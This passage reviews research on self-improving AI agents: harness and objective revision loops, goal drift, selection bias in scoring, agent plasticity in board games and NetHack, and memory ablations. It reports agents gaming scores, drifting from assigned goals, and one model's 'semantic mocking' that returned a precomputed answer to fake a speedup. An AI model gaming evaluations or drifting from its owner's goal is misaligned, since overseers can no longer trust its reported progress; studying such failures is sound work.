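A loop can also make an agent worse while its criteria stay the same. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted update can raise a time-limited score while the true score falls. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but each takes longer than the test allows, so it scores 0. Each revision makes one task fast enough and breaks another. After five revisions the agent scores 5, but it can solve only those five tasks, however long it has. A later test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

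The experimental evidence is mixed. *RSI-Env* (2026) gave agents broad goals and let them improve themselves without benchmark scores. An agent with a general goal revised its harness and raised its accuracy on difficult science questions from 65.2% to 73.2%, but its accuracy on short factual questions fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. An agent told to improve its knowledge rose to 88.0% on the factual questions but fell to 53.0% on the science questions. Either agent would have looked successful if tested only on the type of question where it improved.

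*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. An outer loop repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness and selected versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested three generations on 38 programming cases unlike those used for selection. The first agent gamed the score in 55% of them, a later one in 39%, and the last still did so in 32%. An agent designed by people gamed it in 39%. Selecting by a score therefore doesn't always make gaming worse.

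### When the purpose itself drifts

An agent can also drift from its objective without anyone revising it. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news stories and emails pushed the agent towards another, such as cutting emissions. No message directly told it to change goals.

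The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a simple statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them firmly to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift in every case.

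The agents also received a temporary goal meant to serve the main one, such as making money first to cut emissions later. The longer an agent had pursued the temporary goal, the more it drifted from the main one afterwards. The web-shop agent that ends up chasing visitors makes the same mistake.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several of them drifted too. Some worked out the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the inherited shares that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. A new run that starts with an old run's history may therefore inherit its drift.

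In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the agent's instructions with its opposite after 15 steps but left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new one, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An outer loop that revises an objective should therefore start the next run with a fresh context, or the agent may keep working towards the old objective.

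These experiments concern drift within a single history, under pressure the researchers designed, so they don't measure how often an outer loop would rewrite a purpose on its own.

### Keeping the revisions honest

A loop that revises its objectives, like one that rewrites its prompts, shouldn't be able to edit the owner's purpose. SAGA gives the planner and analyser the scientist's original goal in every round, even after the objectives change. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) goes further and lists what its loop may change, including several prompts and a description of how the environment behaves. The loop may not change the evaluator, the tasks or their meaning, or any permission or security rules. After each episode, the model can propose at most one change.

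Changes to the criteria need a log, just as changes to instructions do. SAGA saves the objectives, scoring programs, reports and candidates from every round. Without this record, nobody could have noticed that the planner had reduced the weight on binding.

A log doesn't make scores comparable, though. Suppose an outer loop decides to count items that customers put in their baskets as well as orders. The weekly score goes from 50 to 130, which looks like a triumph until someone scores both versions of the shop in both ways:

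| Version of the shop | Orders | Orders plus items in baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 50 | 140 |
| After the revision | 45 | 130 |

The shop got worse by either measure. Comparing 50 with 130 mixes a change in the shop with a change in the ruler.

Old scores can do harm even when the new criteria are better. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly speed up programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. One shortcut was to reuse an earlier answer instead of checking again. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that permission could be withdrawn elsewhere without the program detecting it. They then added tests for the new rules.

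In 22 of 48 searches, the loop kept choosing an unsafe program because of its high score on the old tests, even though the archive already contained a correct one. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the stored programs with the current tests, all 48 searches ended with a correct program. On separate tests that the loop had never used, 3 of the 48 chosen programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the loop kept the old scores. Rescoring therefore prevented most of the unsafe choices, but it only helped with faults that the tests could detect.

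The loop also needs a rule for when nothing passes the new tests. If it keeps the current version, it will go on running a program that has just failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there isn't one.

The last safeguard is human approval. In the antibiotic task, SAGA's results were about as good without people as with them, so approval may not raise scores much. It is mainly useful for catching revisions that raise the score but work against the task's purpose, which can't be detected from the score alone. An owner doesn't have to approve every revision. The web-shop agent could add a stricter test without asking, but need permission to drop a criterion, loosen a threshold or reduce the weight of a measure on which it has been doing badly.

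## Measuring improvement across runs

An outer loop can carefully revise an agent's prompt, harness and objective without improving the agent. Checking for improvement requires measuring V, the agent's expected score on held-out tasks, before and after the revisions. The difference is often only a few points, and luck or extra attempts can easily produce one that small.

### Testing saved copies of the agent

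Suppose the owner of the web shop wants to know whether the agent has become better at fixing checkout faults. A sound test would go like this:

1. Before the first run, set some faults aside for testing. Keep them, and the agent's scores on them, out of everything the agent and the outer loop can read.
2. Let the agent work, and save a copy of its carried state every ten runs or so. Each copy is a checkpoint.
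3. Start fresh sessions from each checkpoint and score them on the held-out faults. Afterwards, throw away anything the agent wrote, or it will learn from the test.
4. Record how much computation the agent had spent on learning by each checkpoint.
5. Repeat the whole process several times from the beginning.
6. Give the same held-out faults to an agent without memory, and to one that spends the learning computation on extra attempts instead.

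The procedure tests the agent at several checkpoints because a single test at the end could miss a peak in performance or come just after a bad edit.

The measured improvement can depend on which held-out tasks are chosen. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an outer loop to revise a harness based on three tasks about making software run faster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new harness raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. It showed no clear gain on other kinds of work.

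The tasks need checking too. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* describes an audit of 74 tasks that agents often failed in the Toolathlon benchmark. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and only 35 also showed a fault in the agent. An agent that keeps failing a broken task may have nothing to learn from it. The audit looked only at frequently failed tasks, so it doesn't give the benchmark's overall error rate.

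### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose an outer loop has produced ten versions of an agent, and all ten are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%. Each version attempts its own set of 50 tasks. The standard error of each measured success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of ten such measurements lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, and 1.54 × 7.1 is about 11 points. So the best-looking version will appear to succeed about 61% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

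A fresh test set removes this bias. Good luck on the first 50 tasks doesn't carry over to 50 new ones, so the winner's expected score on the new tasks is 50%. The new score is still noisy and could well be 43% or 57%, but it is no more likely to be too high than too low. The bias returns if the owner uses the new scores to choose again, for example by running all ten versions on the second test and picking the highest score.

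Usually some versions really are better. Let s be the standard deviation of their true success rates and e the standard error of each measurement. If the measurement errors are independent, the winner's score overstates its true success rate by about

1.54 × e² / √(s² + e²)

If s and e are both 7.1 points, the winner appears 15.4 points better than the average version, but half of that lead is real, so the measured lead overstates the improvement by 7.7 points. With 200 tasks per version instead of 50, e falls to 3.5 points and the overstatement falls to 2.4.

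A loop that keeps any change with a higher score runs into the same problem one change at a time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates the false gain when no change makes any difference and the measurement errors are independent. The second score then has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. After 99 useless changes, the loop will have accepted about four and will report a gain of 2.5 standard errors. With 50 tasks per score, that is about 18 points, even though the expected gain on a fresh test is zero. Researchers can also estimate the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, so that the agent can't learn anything from it.

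### How much real loops overstate

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the bias in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions into categories, sorting bank customers' queries, or solving school maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of tasks. Hu and Tang then compared the loop's scores with accuracy on 600 held-out tasks.

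When the loops chose between versions using 16 tasks, their final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the bank queries setting with 16 tasks, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

GEPA, which rewrites prompts from traces, also selects them by validation score. When Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation tasks, starting from an already good prompt, that score rose by 25 points on both of their question sets. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this bias doesn't affect them.

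Hu and Tang ran a small audit that scored only the first and last instructions on 64 fresh tasks, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains. When two versions attempt the same tasks, only tasks where their results differ add noise. If they differ on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.2 / 64), or 5.6 points. With 400 tasks, it falls to 2.2 points.

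Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for deciding which changes a loop keeps, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. On the question-sorting task, two models scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than under the simple rule when each change had to produce a statistically significant gain, presumably because this requirement also rejected many useful changes. So the release step of an outer loop can be fairly permissive, as long as nobody uses its scores to measure progress.

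### Repeating the whole run

Testing one checkpoint many times gives a precise score for that checkpoint but doesn't show whether the learning process would work again. Suppose five complete runs of the web-shop agent end with gains of 12, 9, −3, 1 and −4 points. The average gain is 3 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the process may not help at all. An owner who ran it once and got the 12-point gain couldn't discover this by retesting that checkpoint.

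*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-evaluates two methods that store written lessons. Agents' scores on long tasks are already noisy, and the learning loop can amplify the noise because a lucky or unlucky episode affects what the agent stores. Task order also mattered. The expected gain was 1.5%, but performance fell by 4.5% when the researchers shuffled the tasks. A benchmark may list similar tasks next to each other, so that a lesson from one helps with the next, but real work doesn't always come in that order.

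*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) measures noise by running an agent twice on 86 held-out tasks with its memory unchanged. The two averages were the same, but the interval around the difference ran from −7 to +7 points, so a 3-point difference between two versions in this experiment could be noise. The memories from three separate learning runs all beat the starting memory by more than this noise could explain.

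### No memory, or more attempts

An agent can also score better because the tasks have become easier or the provider has updated the model. An agent without memory that does the same tasks at the same time would benefit equally, so comparing the two cancels out these effects. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses such a baseline and adds an agent that receives its recent history without any summary. If an agent with written lessons doesn't outperform the one with plain history, writing the lessons didn't help. The study also tests whether learning new tasks makes the agent worse at earlier ones, and whether the agent can revise a rule that used to be right.

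But an agent with memory has used more computation than one without, and the agent without memory could raise its success rate just by trying again, according to the formula for repeated attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method in the table had a budget of five attempts per task, except the single attempt. The figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

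| Method | Correct final answer, without tests to check it | At least one success in five, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

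Revising the harness looks impressive beside a single attempt: 79.0% compared with 67.6%. Beside five ordinary attempts it looks like a waste of effort.

A revised harness could still be worthwhile if it helped with later tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore used 45 tasks to revise the harness, another 10 to choose a version, and the remaining 34 to test it. The average was 63.2% with both the original and revised harnesses.

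The result was different in games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to work out each game by playing it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could write tools, notes and instructions for itself, and 43.3 when it could only refine its play. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1 in the same two conditions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the terminal tasks depend little on the harness, while these games leave more room to improve and give detailed feedback. But the agent revised its harness separately for each game and never had to use it on a new one. The budget also counted actions in the game, so the agent that wrote tools may have used more computation.

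### Agent plasticity

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested whether frontier models with frozen weights get better at games they haven't played before. Their agents started with nothing saved and went through 20 rounds of learning in chess, Go and Hex:

1. The agent plays a set of training games, each in a fresh context. It can use the tools and notes it has saved.
2. The same model then studies the records of those games. In chess it also sees a strong program's rating of each of its moves.
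3. It writes or revises Python tools, strategies and notes. The harness keeps them only if they load and run properly.
4. The agent plays held-out games with the new tools and notes. The model never sees the records or scores of these games.

In the harder version of chess, each checkpoint played 16 training games, 12 held-out games against opponents from the same range of strength, and 12 against a stronger opponent. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the score is the percentage of possible points.

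Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3% on the held-out games at the usual strength, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%, a gain about as large as Fable's. Several other models stayed close to their starting scores, and a few got worse, although all had the same opportunities to learn.

Singh and colleagues averaged the later figures over the last five checkpoints, or 60 games, rather than picking the best checkpoint. The starting scores come from only 12 games each and could be off by about 14 points, but chance is still unlikely to explain gains of 36 and 41 points.

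The saved files show what the agents learned. Fable wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks several moves ahead, and improved it after particular mistakes. After it threw away winning positions by repeating moves, it changed how the engine valued repetition. After it failed to win an endgame, it gave the engine more time to search endgames. GPT-5.6 Sol's engine kept a list of bad moves to avoid in specific positions. One of those positions came up again in a held-out game two checkpoints later, and the engine played a better move. Without that entry, later versions of the engine repeated the old mistake, so the entry caused the change, though it helps only when that exact position recurs.

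Results varied in the smaller board games. In Go on a 5×5 board, Fable went from 20% to 80%, while Claude Opus 4.8 got worse. Claude Opus 5 improved until the last checkpoint, when an error in one of its tools made its score drop sharply. Opus 4.8 did improve substantially in Hex, where players try to connect two sides of the board.

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Fable's Go score rose 50 points against them, from 0% to 50%, compared with 60 points against the usual opponents. Hex was an exception for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained 50 points against stronger opponents and 37.5 against the usual ones. Playing stronger opponents tests only a limited kind of transfer, since the game stayed the same and no agent had to apply its chess tools or its way of learning to something else.

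### Gain per dollar

Singh and colleagues define agent plasticity as the gain in held-out score divided by the cost of learning:

P = (S_T − S₀) / C_T

Plasticity is (S_T − S₀) / C_T, where S₀ is the score at the start, S_T is the score at checkpoint T, and C_T is the cost, in thousands of dollars, of all training games and revisions up to T, including rejected revisions. An agent that gains 30 points for $500 has a plasticity of 60 points per $1,000, while one that gains 15 points for $100 has a plasticity of 150.

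This number falls if an agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving. Singh and colleagues avoid penalising long runs by fitting a smooth curve to the scores and measuring plasticity only up to the checkpoint where the curve reaches 90% of its total rise. An agent whose curve rises too little gets a plasticity of zero.

The table gives this measure for the board games, averaged over two levels of chess, Go and Hex. The last column gives average scores in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, over the first three and last five of 41 checkpoints.

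| Model | Board games: points gained per $1,000 | NetHack: early and late scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 | 570, 420 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | 1,500, 1,900 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 700, 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 210, 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 2,000, 6,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not tested | 680, 800 |

Fable ended with the highest scores in the board games but cost about five times as much per point as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 has no such figure because it was still improving slowly when its runs ended.

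The model that learned board games most efficiently got worse at NetHack, and only Claude Opus 5.5 improved reliably. All the models played the same ten new games at each checkpoint and then learned from them, so easier games can't explain why one model improved and the others didn't. But Opus 5.5 started with the highest score, and the agents used different harnesses. Opus 5.5's average also varied widely, and at the tenth checkpoint three of the ten games produced 69% of its points.

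By that checkpoint, Claude Opus 5 had saved 8,237 lines of tools, three times as many as Opus 5.5, but averaged 1,919 points to Opus 5.5's 9,015, so writing more code wasn't the reason for Opus 5.5's lead.

### Tools that agents ignore and tools that fail

A saved tool helps only if the agent uses it. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna made about 98% of its moves without using any of the relevant saved tools or notes. The figure was 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 28% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 used its tools on nearly every move at some early checkpoints but later made at least half its moves without them, although the tools hadn't changed.

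Frequent use of saved tools and notes does not prove that an agent is improving. Fable, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol used saved material on 94% to 98% of relevant moves. They made fewer mistakes than the other models, but 83% to 99% of their mistakes happened while they were using a relevant tool or note. Opus 4.8 used its tools about as often as Fable but had far lower scores. In Go, its share of moves with successful tool use rose to 93% while its held-out score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%.

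GPT-5.5's tool was faulty. The agent kept adding rules against capturing a certain pawn early, but the tool selected moves from a list of prepared openings before those rules could run. At the last checkpoint, the tool still selected the capture from that list, and the agent lost the game. A reminder to use the saved tools would have made no difference to GPT-5.5. It might have helped Luna in earlier rounds, but by the end it could have done harm, because Luna's notes then included an instruction to play the first legal move listed.

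These diagnoses come from a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read each game and the saved files and then judged which mistakes occurred and which tools were relevant. A tool counted as used only if the logs confirmed that the agent had run or read it, but its relevance was still Gemini's judgment. The analysis also doesn't show whether a tool caused a good move or was only in use at the time.

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* reports a more direct test with 13 models, in which researchers altered the agents' saved experience and checked whether their behaviour changed. The agents consistently depended on raw records of earlier work, but often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other saved experience to use. This may partly explain why plain trajectories beat written lessons in the experiments on error reproduction.

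### What plasticity leaves out

Plasticity uses providers' prices as a stand-in for computation. If a provider halved its prices, its model's plasticity would double without any change in how the model learns. The ranking also depends on how well the fitted curve matches the scores and on how much room an agent has to improve, since an agent that starts at 90% can't gain 40 points.

The experiment also lacks a control with equal computation. Fable might have written much the same chess engine if it had spent as long programming without playing any games, since models learn a good deal about chess engines in training. Singh and colleagues suggest giving an agent the same budget for revisions but no feedback from games. Agents with saved tools did get better at new games, but until someone runs this control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from experience.

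Each model went through the learning process only once per game setting, so another attempt by the same model might produce a better or worse engine.

### Erasing experience halfway through

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of experience by removing it from one of two agents working on the same task. They gave seven models research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Near the middle of a run, they made two copies of the work. One agent continued with its history and notes. They restarted the other agent, deleted the notes and stripped the comments from the code, leaving it with only the current solution. They then compared the scores of the next version each agent saved.

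The comparison covers only the next version because an agent that kept working could rediscover what it had lost. Experience raised the average score over 32 tasks for six of the seven models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code's average fell by 0.013, mostly because a few unfinished versions scored zero. Even so, experience raised its score on 17 tasks and lowered it on 10.

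In the sorting task, GPT-5.5 had found that one method was slow and moved on. Without its memory of this, it went straight back to that method. On a cryptography task, however, memory held the agent back. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the better algorithm once, measured it as slow and given up on it. The agent with this memory stuck to the weaker algorithm, while the agent without it tried the better one again, got it right and overtook the other agent.

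This is strong evidence that memory affects the next step within a job. The comparison leaves out the effect of anything the agent had already built into the code, since both copies kept the code. It also doesn't measure the final result, where the restarted agent might catch up, or performance on a new task.

Li and colleagues had each model write lessons from one solved task and use them on new tasks of the same broad kind. Over 19 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, and none of its 57 runs scored zero, compared with 13 of 57 without lessons. Its lessons stressed checking constraints and undoing failed changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell by 0.017. These comparisons exclude tasks that a model had nearly mastered without lessons, and the runs used to exclude those tasks also serve as the baseline. The remaining tasks are therefore more likely to be ones where the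 baseline runs scored low by chance, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

One of Gemini's gains was false. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a task that measured the speed of a program for computing digital fingerprints of data, but the program was no faster. Gemini's lesson recommended a technique it called "semantic mocking", and on this task it calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began. Held-out tasks and repeated runs can't reveal this if the evaluator rewards the same trick every time.

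### Can the agent show where it learned something?

An agent can also give correct answers that it never learned from its own experience. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) checked for this in Outer Wilds, a game about exploring a small solar system. After about 22 minutes the sun explodes and everything resets except the player's knowledge. The game suits a test of memory because players can reach many places only after learning something elsewhere.

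After each of eight episodes, the agent answered 164 questions about the game's world. It had to cite the recorded frames and the location where it had learned each answer. Two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited evidence supported it. Both models also played the game.

GPT-6.1 Sol answered 14.6% of the questions correctly after the first episode and 26.8% after the eighth. But only 26 to 30 of its 44 correct answers at the end had supporting evidence, depending on the judge, and none of the three about timing did. The unsupported answers might have come from guesses, training data about the game, or real experience that the model cited badly.

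Other measures of the same run followed different patterns. The agent discovered nine of the game's recorded clues by the third episode and none afterwards. The number of places it had reached kept rising, from 44 to 57, and its memory grew from 618 records to 1,046. Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third episode, 12 cited only evidence from earlier episodes. The agent may have made better use of old records, or it may have answered differently by chance.

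Yu and Tian also calculate a score that adds a point for each supported correct answer and subtracts one for each unsupported one. Scaled to 100, the score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 over the eight episodes with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, but rose from 8.5 to 9.8 with Gemini as the judge. The judges agreed in 92% of this agent's cases on whether evidence supported a correct answer, but in only 62% of cases for the agent that used Gemini.

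Each version of the agent played the eight episodes only once. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 57 places with its knowledge base and 47 without it, but only the version with the knowledge base had advance notice that it would have to answer questions, so the difference may not be due to memory. The agents also relied on an unreliable program for some of their movements, so a landing that failed because of the program can be mistaken for a failure to learn. Yu and Tian haven't compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts, so it isn't known how often the judges wrongly accept or reject an agent's evidence.
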